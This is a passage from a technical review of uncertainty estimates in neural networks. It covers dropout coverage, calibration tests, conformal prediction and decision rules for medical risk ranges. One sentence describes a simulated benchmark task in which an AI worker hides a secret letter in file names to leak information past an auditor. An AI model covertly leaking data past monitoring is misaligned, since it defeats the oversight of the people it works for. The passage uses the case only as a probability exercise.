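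The dropout ranges had an average width of 0.15. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have to be about 1.7 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. A Bayesian network sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo did better. An ensemble trained on resampled data came close to that network, with coverage slightly below 90%. These results come from one simple simulated problem, so the 67% figure is weak evidence about dropout on photographs.

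Researchers can now run such tests on text as well. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, wrote simulated cases about peer review, company defaults and leaks by an AI worker, and calculated the exact probability of each outcome. In the leak task, a worker hides a secret letter at a fixed position in a file name half of the time. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of m letters. A letter from this group always appears at the position if the worker hid the secret, and appears by chance with probability m/26 otherwise. When it appears, the probability of a leak is therefore

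1 / (1 + m/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

or 0.765 for a group of eight letters. Dai and colleagues scored the single probabilities of 16 models against such values. The same tasks would suit a test of ranges, since a researcher could simply count how often a range contains the exact value.

### Several labels for the same case

Real photographs come without known probabilities, but when many people label the same photograph, the share who choose a class can stand in for its true probability. CIFAR-10H adds at least 50 human labels to each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. ChaosNLI similarly collects repeated judgements about whether one sentence follows from another.

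This share is only an estimate, however. Suppose a class has a true probability of 0.50 for every photograph, and the model's range is always 0.45 to 0.55. Coverage is then 100%, but with 50 labels per photograph the observed share falls inside the range only 52% of the time, so the ranges would look badly wrong. Dai and colleagues add that the shares can depend on how the labelling was organised. The shares also measure disagreement among people, which need not match how often a lesion turns out to be malignant.

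Even two independent labels per case can settle the X-ray example. The chance that both are "cast" is the average of the squared true probabilities, so

variance of the true probabilities = share of scans with two "cast" labels − (overall share of "cast" labels)²

For ambiguous scans this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For clear-cut scans it is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, the highest variance possible.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise this idea to higher-order calibration. A model has this property if, among all cases where it predicts the same distribution of probabilities, the true probabilities follow that distribution. If half the passes for each scan in a group give 0.1 and half give 0.7, then half the scans should have a true probability of 0.1 and half 0.7. Any range that holds 95% of the predicted distribution then contains the true probability for 95% of the group.

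Small errors in the predicted distribution weaken this guarantee quickly. Suppose the predicted and true probabilities in a two-class problem differ by 0.005 on average after the best possible matching. Widening a 90% range by 0.05 at each end then guarantees only 80% coverage.

Two labels per scan are enough to estimate the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. If every scan has a true probability of 0.5, the share of "cast" labels among two is 0 for a quarter of the scans, 0.5 for half and 1 for a quarter. A model that predicts these shares perfectly still gives a much wider distribution than the true one. With k labels and two classes, this error averages at most 1/(2√k), or 0.35 for two labels and 0.05 for 100. In simulated tasks, Dai and colleagues also found that with few labels per case, a model could fit the label shares well and still have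 a large error in the distribution of true probabilities.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H. They trained an ordinary network and sorted photographs into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. They used half of the relabelled photographs to get the distribution of label shares for each group and the other half for testing. The estimates of data uncertainty became more accurate as the number of labels grew, and having more than two clearly helped. Photographs with mostly model uncertainty tended to show objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles, but that people still recognised easily.

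In this version, all photographs in a group get the same range, so the guarantee applies to the group and not to any single photograph. It also requires repeated labels, but Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a health outcome occurs only once per patient.

*Quantifying Intrinsic Uncertainty in Classification via Deep Dirichlet Mixture Networks* (2019) instead trained networks on two or three labels per image to learn a distribution over class probabilities. On handwritten digits sorted into 0–4 and 5–9, coverage was close to or slightly above the nominal level, for levels between 75% and 95%. This is encouraging, but these networks could learn how far the true probabilities varied from image to image by using the extra labels, which dropout networks trained on single labels don't have.

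### Does the set contain a calibrated prediction?

With only one label per case, a weaker test is possible. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, take the predictions of several passes or networks and ask whether any weighted average of them is calibrated. The test has three steps:

1. Search for the weights that give the lowest calibration error on held-out examples.
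2. Pick weights at random, generate artificial labels from the resulting probabilities and measure the calibration error. Repeating this shows how large the error can be by chance when a prediction is calibrated.
3. Reject the set if the lowest error on the real labels is larger than almost all of the chance errors.

The second step is needed because the error measured on a finite sample is almost never exactly zero. Dai and colleagues measured calibration within subgroups and found a nonzero error even for the exact probabilities.

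The test of Mortier and colleagues combines the predictions in a set using the same weights for every input. If one network is reliable for birds and another for trucks, there may be no fixed weights that make the combined prediction calibrated, even though the set contains the right probabilities for both. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, therefore train a small network to choose the weights for each input. Both studies used ten dropout passes or ten separately trained networks.

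| Test | Dropout: sets rejected | Deep ensemble: sets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mortier and colleagues, confidence only | 8 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Mortier and colleagues, each class | 19 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Jürgens and colleagues, all classes jointly | 10 of 16 | 2 of 8 |

In the last row, each set counts twice because Jürgens and colleagues tested it with two measures of calibration error. On CIFAR-100, the test using squared error rejected all six sets, while the test using log loss rejected only two.

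A rejection by the more flexible test is evidence that some true probabilities lie outside the set, because if the set contained them for every input, some choice of weights would give calibrated predictions. The test can still wrongly reject a set that contains them all, either by chance or because the small network failed to find the right weights.

A pass is much less informative. The range 0.45 to 0.55 passes for the clear-cut X-rays because it contains the calibrated value 0.5, yet its coverage is zero. Very wide sets also pass easily. Mortier and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that passed the confidence test at a dropout rate of 0.6, although its accuracy had fallen to 30%, from 77% at a rate of 0.1. The results favour deep ensembles over dropout, but they do not show how often either method's ranges contain the true probability.

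Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, proposed a score for comparing models with different kinds of output. They turn every prediction into a credal set and compute

score = distance from the label to the set + λ × imprecision of the set

where lower is better and the user chooses λ. The distance is the log loss of whichever prediction in the set gives the correct label the highest probability. For a single probability the imprecision is zero, and the score is the ordinary log loss.

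This score is useful for stating a preference between accuracy and precision, but it does not test coverage. Suppose the true probability of melanoma is exactly 0.3. With λ = 1, reporting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.61, while the range 0 to 0.43 gives 0.55. The wide range scores better even though no uncertainty about the probability remains, and a different λ would favour a different width. This happens because the score measures the distance to the label, which is always 0 or 1, and not to the true probability.

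### Intervals for observable quantities

Coverage is much easier to check in regression, because the interval is for the outcome itself. *Beyond Car Sharing* (Lobato, Achir and Viana, 2026) predicts how much computing power the cars near a base station could lend one second later. It uses simulated capacity based on the movements of Beijing taxis and compares three methods at 45 stations. The table gives medians for nominal 95% intervals, with widths in trillions of operations per second. The last column is the average gap, in percentage points, between nominal and actual coverage at four levels from 50% to 95%.

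| Method | Coverage (%) | Width | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.0 | 1,006 | 19.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.1 | 313 | 18.0 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 95.7 | 287 | 13.2 |

Dropout's intervals were too wide here, more than three times as wide as the variational network's. The variational network's coverage was near-perfect at 95.7%, partly because Lobato and colleagues had tuned its temperature for the 95% level. Its coverage was still far off at other levels, so good coverage at one level does not establish good coverage at another.

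Other studies found dropout better calibrated. In *Parameters Estimation for the Cosmic Microwave Background with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), nominal 95.5% intervals contained the true values of three cosmological parameters between 93.6% and 95.7% of the time. One of the two networks needed an adjustment after training to achieve this. *Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports roughly correct 95% and 99% intervals on simulated data, provided the dropout rate is the one that gives the best accuracy on new data.

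These results are weak evidence about probability ranges, because a regression interval combines the spread of the passes with the noise in the outcome. Suppose model uncertainty is 8% of the total variance, as it was after ten trials in the counting example, and a method ignores it completely. If the errors are bell-shaped, the method's 95% intervals still contain 94% of outcomes. The spread of the passes could therefore be badly wrong with little effect on coverage.

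The effect is larger where model uncertainty makes up more of the total. *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025) tested 95% intervals on four datasets. For single networks from a deep ensemble, median coverage ranged from 51% to 94% across the datasets. Pooling the networks raised it to between 87% and 100%. Single dropout networks had median coverage of 94% to 100%, but on one dataset coverage for individual networks fell as low as 70%.

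### Using held-out data to set the width

Conformal prediction repairs coverage without assuming that the posterior is right. It needs a model and a set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. For a classifier, a simple version works as follows:

1. Give each held-out example a score of 1 minus the average probability of its correct class.
2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With 99 examples and a target of 95%, it is the 95th smallest score.
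3. For a new input, output every class whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.80, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20. A lesion with a melanoma probability of 0.30 gets "melanoma or harmless mole", and one with 0.10 gets only "harmless mole".

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new examples is equally likely. The score of the new example's correct class is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so it is at or below the cut-off at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated, although a poor network gives larger sets. Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new examples may then have systematically higher scores.

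Conformal prediction guarantees that its sets of possible labels contain the correct one 95% of the time across all patients, but not for each patient or disease. If 10% of lesions are melanomas and the rest are moles, the sets can contain the correct label for 99% of moles but only 59% of melanomas and still reach 95% overall.

In regression, the passes can determine how the interval's width varies between inputs, while the held-out data determine its overall scale. The score is the absolute error of the average prediction divided by the standard deviation of the passes. If the 95th smallest of 99 scores is 3.0, the interval is the average plus or minus three standard deviations. Halving every standard deviation would double the scores and leave the intervals unchanged, so the standard deviations' overall scale doesn't matter, but their relative sizes do. If they don't increase in gaps between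 training examples, the intervals there will still be too narrow.

Daniel Bethell and colleagues combined dropout with conformal prediction in 2024. Their method runs passes on each input until the variance settles, which saves computation on easy inputs, and then applies a conformal procedure to the result. It produces sets of labels in classification and intervals for outcomes in regression. Its guarantee applies to the labels and outcomes, not to the probability of melanoma.

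*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) aims to cover the true class probabilities. Each training and held-out example is labelled with a probability for every class instead of a single class. The score measures how far the model's prediction is from those probabilities, and the credal set contains every distribution whose distance from the prediction is within the cut-off. With two classes and the absolute difference as the score, a cut-off of 0.12 would turn an average probability of 0.30 into the range 0.18 to 0.42. Under exchangeability, these sets contain the true probabilities with at least the chosen frequency.

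The X-ray example shows why single labels are not enough for this. A method with one label per scan gets the same data whether the scans are ambiguous or clear-cut. In the clear-cut situation it cannot distinguish the two kinds of scan, so to guarantee 95% coverage it would have to give nearly every scan a useless range that includes both 0 and 1.

In practice, the probabilities for conformal credal sets usually have to come from several people labelling each example, so the guarantee applies to the observed shares of opinion. A set built from 50 dermatologists' votes on each photograph would be likely to contain the share who would vote for melanoma, but biopsies might find melanoma much more or less often than that.

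## Does a decision-maker need the range, or only the average?

Researchers can check average probabilities against ordinary labels, but they can rarely check ranges. Reporting a range is only worthwhile if it can lead to better decisions than the average alone. Standard decision theory implies that a range cannot do this for a single decision that someone has to make now. A range becomes useful when one of the assumptions behind this result fails.

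### Why one decision needs only the average

Suppose a doctor must either treat a lesion or leave it, and the loss L(a, y) depends only on the action a and the outcome y. Under one setting of the weights, the expected loss of an action is the sum of L(a, y) p(y | x, w) over the outcomes. Averaging over the posterior gives

∫ Σ L(a, y) p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw = Σ L(a, y) p(y | x, D)

because the losses do not depend on w. The right-hand side contains only the average probability of each outcome. Two posteriors with the same averages therefore give every action the same expected loss, however much their spreads differ.

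For example, suppose the loss is 4 for a missed melanoma, 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct decision. If the average probability of melanoma is q, the expected loss is 4q for leaving the lesion and 1 − q for treating it, so the doctor should treat when q exceeds 0.2. Patient A's risk is 0.15 for certain. Patient B's risk is 0.05 with probability 0.75 and 0.45 with probability 0.25.

| Patient | Possible risks | Average | Expected loss if left | Expected loss if treated |
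|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.05 or 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The doctor should treat neither patient at once, even though B has one chance in four of a risk more than twice the threshold.

The principle of minimising expected loss under one's own beliefs goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in the 1950s. Pearl applied it to a coin from a gambler's basement in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), a paper that dates from 1987. The coin has a 0.8 probability of being fair, a 0.1 probability of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 0.1 probability of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 but averages 0.5, so anyone forced to bet on the next toss should bet as if the coin were fair. Pearl limited this claim to a single event. The chance of two heads in a row is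 0.252 for this coin and 0.250 for a fair one, because both tosses share the same unknown bias.

The result does not make repeated passes unnecessary, because the average can differ from the point estimate. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. A fitted model gives 0.051. Refitting it many times on resampled data gives risks with a mean of 0.047, which favours no biopsy. The choice matters little so close to the threshold, however. A threshold of 0.05 means that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and at a risk of 0.047 the expected harms of the two choices differ by only 0.06 of a false alarm.

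A cautious doctor might treat only patients whose whole range lies above the threshold. This rule amounts to a significance test, and it does harm. For example, it would leave untreated a patient with an average risk of 0.30 and a range of 0.15 to 0.50. The expected loss would then be 1.20, and treating the patient would reduce it to 0.70.

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, make the same argument about choosing between strategies. Someone who must catch a train should take a bus that arrives in time on 70% of trips over one that does so on 67%, even if the difference could be due to chance. In their hypothetical study of 600 patients, using a prediction model is equivalent to sparing 9 in 100 patients a biopsy without missing more cancers. Yet even with 5,000 patients, the model's confidence interval would include results worse than a biopsy for everyone.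 Waiting for statistical significance would therefore mean withholding a model that probably helps.

### What further information is worth

Now suppose that a test can reveal B's true risk, though not whether the lesion is a melanoma. If the risk is 0.05, the doctor leaves the lesion, at an expected loss of 0.20. If it is 0.45, the doctor treats it, at an expected loss of 0.55. Before the result is known, the expected loss is

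0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.2875

compared with 0.60 without the test. The doctor should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.3125 for it. The same test is worth nothing for A, whose risk is already known.

This difference is the value of information, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analysed in 1961. When the average is below the threshold, as it is here, learning the true risk is worth

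(cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm) × average excess of the true risk over the threshold

where risks below the threshold count as zero excess. For B this is 5 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.3125 again.

*A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (Heckerman and Jimison, 2013), another paper from 1987, works through a $5,000 bet on a football match. The chance of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on a player's suspension, the weather and a bonus. It averages 0.53, so accepting the bet is worth $300 on average. Waiting until the three facts are known adds about $140, because the gambler can then decline in the one situation where the chance of winning is only 0.4. Heckerman and Jimison conclude that low confidence in a probability should signal that more information might be worth getting.

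A wide range is only a flag, because it may have no effect on the decision. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* considers doctors who prescribe statins when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 0.1. A range of 0.3 to 0.95 may be acceptable, because every value in it leads to the same prescription, while the narrower range of 0.05 to 0.3 may not be, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold. Similarly, if a miss were only as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treating B would be 0.5. Both of B's possible risks would be below that, so the test could not change the decision.

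The decision-maker must also be able to obtain the information. Pearl discusses an example from David Spiegelhalter, in which a patient has a 10% chance of stomach cancer. A specialist may delay an endoscopy while there are still useful questions to ask, then reasonably perform one once further answers would not change the probability much, even if it is still 10%. Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer any questions. The specialist is no more confident in the 10% after the refusal, but no longer has a reason to wait.

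### Referring middling averages or wide ranges

Referral means passing a case to a person or a further test. C. K. Chow, working on machines that read printed characters, showed in 1970 when a classifier should refer a case instead of deciding it. If every error carries a loss of 1 and every referral a loss of d, the classifier should refer a case when the average probability of its most likely class is below 1 − d. Chow's rule therefore refers cases with middling averages and ignores the spread.

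A course text, *Decisions* (2024), has an example with the same structure. With a mild treatment, patients lose four years of life if they have a disease and none if they do not. With an intensive treatment, these losses are reversed, and with an intermediate one, patients lose one year either way. The intermediate treatment is best when the probability of disease is between 25% and 75%. Chow's rule gives the same limits when the loss from a referral is a quarter of the loss from an error.

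An exercise in the text describes a patient who is equally likely to belong to a group in which 10% are ill or one in which 90% are. No test can identify the group. The average probability of illness is 50%, so the intermediate treatment is best. It loses one year, while each of the others has an expected loss of two. If a test could identify the group, the expected loss would fall to 0.4 years. Someone whose risk was known to be exactly 50% would get the same treatment but gain nothing from such a test.

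Whether Chow's rule is right for a clinic depends on what the clinic's referrals achieve. The table gives the value of two further steps for patients A and B, before subtracting each step's cost.

| Further step | Worth for A | Worth for B |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist works out the true risk | 0 | 0.3125 |
| A biopsy settles the diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If a biopsy carries a loss of 0.40, both patients should have one, and only their average probability matters. If there is no biopsy and seeing the specialist carries a loss of 0.10, only B should go. A clinic that used Chow's rule for specialist referrals would make the same decision for both patients.

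A common way to use ranges is to refer patients whose range contains the threshold. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) uses risk intervals in this way to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. Riley and colleagues also suggest calculating how much of a patient's distribution lies on each side of the threshold. Neither approach accounts for how much harm a wrong decision would do. Three cases with a threshold of 0.2 illustrate this.

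| Possible risks | Share above 0.2 | Does the 95% range contain 0.2? | Value of learning the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 or 0.21, equally likely | 50% | yes | 0.025 |
| 0.05 (75%) or 0.45 (25%) | 25% | yes | 0.3125 |
| 0.05 (98%) or 0.95 (2%) | 2% | no | 0.075 |

The patient with a risk of 0.19 or 0.21 looks the most ambiguous but would gain the least from referral. The patient with a 2% chance of a very high risk would gain three times as much, but a clinic that looked only at 95% ranges would not refer that patient. Software can compute the value of information directly if it has the output from each dropout pass.

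This calculation depends on an accurate spread. If every dropout pass for B fell between 0.12 and 0.18, the software would value the specialist's opinion at zero. Djupskås and colleagues found that the width of the dropout band stayed nearly constant, even where there were no training data. A clinic that used such a band to decide which patients to refer could miss the unfamiliar cases that most need a second look.

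### Shared errors, unknown odds and distrust of the model

The result about averages concerns one decision, but a hospital applies the same network to many patients. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a risk of 0.15 and nobody treats them. About 150 have melanoma, give or take 11. Now suppose that all 1,000 are like B and share a single error, so that either everyone's risk is 0.05 or everyone's is 0.45. The hospital will then miss either about 50 melanomas or about 450. The expected number is still 150, so the expected loss is the same as before if each miss adds the same loss. The expected loss is higher if 450 late diagnoses would overwhelm the hospital.

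A shared error also means that early patients' outcomes provide information about later patients. Among the first 50, two or three melanomas would suggest the low risk and about 22 would suggest the high one. If the doctor learns these outcomes in time, they can treat the other 950 patients correctly and save an expected 0.3125 for each. A user can't tell from separate ranges whether patients share an error, but can find out by running all the patients through the same draw of the weights in each pass and seeing how much the total varies.

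Some people also dislike unknown odds in themselves. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of red for the unknown urn can justify this, because red and black would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one. On the expected-loss view, this preference is a mistake. Others consider it reasonable caution and propose rules based on the worst case or the worst part of the distribution, which require more than the average.

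A decision-maker who distrusts the model also has reason to look beyond the average. The decision to leave B untreated depends on the weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the higher risk had a weight of 0.40, B's average would be 0.21 and the doctor should treat B. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) questions why someone unsure of a probability should be sure of the weights given to its possible values. In a dropout network, these weights depend partly on the dropout rate, which someone may have chosen for accuracy.

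A decision-maker can also distrust the range. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the type of model, the handling of the data and the hospital that supplied the patients, and tested every model on the same 100 patients. They then repeated this with larger training sets, using synthetic patients. The table shows the average width of the 95% range for one patient, and the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether the risk was below 0.1.

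| What varied | Width, 400 training patients | Width, 10,000 training patients | Disagreement, 400 | Disagreement, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of patients | 0.22 | 0.04 | 6% | 1% |
| Also the model, the data handling and the hospital | not given | 0.39 | 12% | 11% |

A range from one network corresponds at best to the first row. With 10,000 patients it would look reassuringly narrow, although other defensible choices would have given very different risks. The figure of 0.39 depends on which choices Barreñada and colleagues included. They also found that the models remained useful for patients as a group and argue that this is enough to justify using one, but two equally useful models can still give the same patient opposite advice.

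### Is the split between two kinds of uncertainty useful?

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the distinction between model uncertainty and data uncertainty is the wrong starting point for decisions. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance under squared error and the entropy under log loss. With the doctor's losses, it is the smaller of 4q and 1 − q, which is 0.60 for both A and B. It is greatest at a risk of 0.2, where the two actions have the same expected loss, rather than at 0.5. The value of information is the expected fall in this uncertainty when new data arrive.

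Bickford Smith and colleagues object to the split because two terms have to cover too many quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the passes and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, which can all differ widely. Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is only an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. In simple simulations with exact inference, the estimate was often poor when data were scarce. Mutual information still helps in choosing which examples to label, and they attribute this to its tracking how much information the next label would provide about the model's weights.

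Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, grant that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who must make a decision. They still defend separating model uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, because more knowledge can reduce only model uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites another defense of this distinction, a paper whose title describes it as "Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning".

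Both sides would treat patients A and B alike when no further information is available, and both would say that only B's risk estimate can improve. They disagree about whether a measure of model uncertainty is useful without a particular decision in mind. Patient B's case supports Bickford Smith and colleagues, because B's spread is the same whether the treatment threshold is 0.2 or 0.5, but the test is valuable at only one of these thresholds. Developers often do not know their users' thresholds, but they can supply the output of each pass and let users apply their own losses.

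### Should doctors and patients see a range?

There is a similar dispute in medicine, where Riley and colleagues argue that clinical models should report the uncertainty of their predictions. The CRASH tool for brain injuries already does so. For one invented patient, it gives a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 0.48 to 0.69. Riley and colleagues also trained a model of deaths after heart attacks on only 500 patients. It gave one person a risk of 0.24, with a range of about 0.08 to 0.58. The average alone would not show how little data supported the estimate. Ranges can also reveal groups that the training data represent poorly. In one study Riley and colleagues cite, a model's predictions were more uncertain for Black cancer patients than for others.

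One argument for reporting the range is ethical. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it had been. The member thought that knowing the range might have changed the treatment and would have left the family better informed.

Critics reply that a probability already expresses uncertainty. Gerds and Kattan (2021), in *Medical Risk Prediction Models*, write that confidence intervals around predicted probabilities are of limited use, mainly because of how people interpret them. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) objects to an interval around expected utility on the grounds that the average already reflects the uncertainty and that every such interval would need another around it. These arguments are sound when a doctor must act at once, but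 they do not address whether to order another test.

Evidence on how the public reacts to ranges is mixed. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in several studies took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of the opposite. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust, but women with more education generally wanted patients to see it.

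The two camps are closer than they first appear. Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing ranges to every patient by default, and Kattan once supplied a range himself. In a 1997 chart for men having prostate surgery, he and Scardino told doctors to state the predicted percentage plus or minus 10 points. The width was the same for everyone, so it could not show which patients' estimates were unreliable.

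In a keynote, Steyerberg (2026) suggested giving the "number of patients like you" instead of an interval. This is the number of similar patients whose results would give an equally precise estimate of the risk, calculated as q(1 − q) divided by the variance of the risk. For B it is 0.1275/0.03, or about four patients. That may be easier to understand than "0.05 to 0.45", but it does not show whether the range crosses a threshold.

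Riley and colleagues compare two men who each have an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.005, with a range of 0.001 to 0.10. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy. A healthy man of 40 might worry that his risk could be as high as 0.10 and ask for more information. The range helps the younger man if a further test could show where in it his risk lies. If no such test exists, he too should decide by the average.

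## Which decision rules use the whole range?

Minimising expected loss requires only the average probability, because expected loss weights each value in the range by its plausibility under the posterior. Some decision-makers do not trust those weights, and others care more about disasters than about averages, so different rules suit each group.

Patients A and B from the earlier example show how the rules differ. The loss is 4 for a missed melanoma and 1 for a false alarm. A's risk is 0.15 for certain. B's risk lies between 0.05 and 0.45 and also averages 0.15.

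### The least bad worst case

Gamma-maximin treats every probability in the range (the set Gamma) as possible and gives none of them a weight. For each action, the user finds the highest expected loss that any probability in the range gives, then picks the action for which this loss is lowest. The rule assumes that the range contains the true probability and that the user has no reliable information about where in the range it lies.

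Leaving B untreated is worst if the risk is 0.45, with an expected loss of 4 × 0.45 = 1.80. Treating B is worst if the risk is 0.05, with an expected loss of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The rule therefore treats B, although on average treating loses 0.85 and leaving only 0.60. For A, whose range is a single point, the rule agrees with the average and leaves the lesion alone. With these costs, it treats whenever

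4 × upper limit > 1 − lower limit

The rule leads to more interventions. If the average of 0.15 is right, treating 1,000 patients like B causes about 850 false alarms to avoid about 150 misses, for a total loss of 850 instead of 600. A patient with an average risk of 0.02 and a range of 0 to 0.26 would also get treatment, at an expected loss of 0.98 instead of 0.08. If the range is 0 to 1, all patients get treatment, whatever the photograph shows.

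The decision also depends only on the ends of the range, which are its least reliable part. If the probabilities from the dropout passes for another lesion follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.04, four reasonable ways of reporting the range lead to two different decisions.

| Range | Limits | Worst loss if left | Worst loss if treated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
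| Lowest to highest of 10 passes | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.91 | leave |
| 95% range | 0.07 to 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.93 | leave |
| Lowest to highest of 100 passes | 0.05 to 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 | treat |
| 99% range | 0.05 to 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.95 | treat |

Ranges that are too narrow cause the opposite problem. If every pass for B fell between 0.12 and 0.18, the rule would leave B untreated and offer no protection against the risk of 0.45.

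In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) put an interval around the output of one evidential network. They use held-out inputs to choose a width that limits how far, on average, the interval understates a decision's risk compared with a larger reference model's estimate. This makes the width less arbitrary, but the guarantee is relative to the reference model, which may be wrong.

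### Keeping every action that could be best

E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps every action that minimises expected loss for at least one probability in the range. For B it keeps both actions, because not treating is best below 0.2 and treating is best above it. The rule doesn't require weighting the probabilities in the range, but it often keeps more than one action, so the doctor needs another reason to choose between them.

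Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility can contradict each other when there is a third action. Suppose a biopsy settles the diagnosis but is so unpleasant that it carries a loss of 0.85 whatever it finds. The worst expected losses for B are then 1.80 for leaving, 0.95 for treating and 0.85 for the biopsy, so gamma-maximin selects the biopsy. E-admissibility rules it out because it is not the best action at any probability. At a risk of 0.2, leaving and treating both have an expected loss of 0.80, and at every other risk one of them has a lower expected loss than that. A third rule, maximality, rejects an action only if some single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. It keeps all three actions, because leaving has a higher expected loss than the biopsy at high risks and treating has a higher one at low risks.

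*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) describes three bets. One pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and the third pays 0.4 either way. The event's probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Gamma-maximin picks the sure 0.4, because each of the other bets could have an expected value as low as 0.25.

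They object that gamma-maximin violates the independence principle of expected utility theory, as their bets show. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two risky bets the player gets. The chance of winning is then exactly 0.5, whatever the event's probability, so a player who follows gamma-maximin prefers the coin toss to the sure 0.4. But once the coin has landed, the player holds one of the risky bets and wants to abandon the plan for the sure 0.4, although the coin revealed nothing about the event. E-admissibility satisfies the principle. None of the three rules, however, can lead someone to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

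Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares these rules with others, including gamma-maximax, an optimistic rule that picks the action with the most favourable best case. For B, the smallest possible loss is 0.20 from leaving the lesion alone and 0.55 from treating it, so gamma-maximax picks leaving it alone. Any caution therefore comes from the decision rule rather than from the range itself.

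### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share τ of outcomes, where the user chooses τ. It accounts for bad luck rather than uncertainty about the probabilities. If doctors leave many patients like A untreated, 15% of them lose 4 and the rest lose nothing. The worst 20% of outcomes are that 15% plus another 5% with no loss, so the CVaR at τ = 0.2 is (0.15 × 4)/0.20 = 3. Treating such patients has a CVaR of 1, because the worst 20% of outcomes are all false alarms, each with a loss of 1.

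The next table applies the rules to both patients. The last row takes the CVaR at whichever probability in the range makes it highest.

| What the doctor minimises | A, left | A, treated | B, left | B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at the average probability | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Worst expected loss over the range | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 0.95 |
| CVaR at the average probability, τ = 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
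| Worst CVaR over the range, τ = 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Under CVaR, both patients receive treatment, and the rule does not distinguish between them at the average probability. It therefore does not use the range unless someone adds a worst case over it, as in the last row. CVaR also assumes that the probabilities are right, and it depends most on the probabilities of rare, high-loss outcomes, which are especially hard to estimate.

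### Joining credal sets to CVaR

In October 2026, Löhr and colleagues argued that a cautious decision-maker needs both kinds of protection. Gamma-maximin alone can accept a well-known but severe risk if it is favourable on average, while CVaR alone can miss a risk that the data do not yet show. They start from another formula for CVaR,

CVaR = minimum over v of [ v + (1/τ) × average of max(loss − v, 0) ]

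in which v acts as a threshold and only the part of a loss above it counts. Their rule chooses the action a that minimises

max over q in the credal set of Σ q(y) × max(L(a, y) − v, 0)

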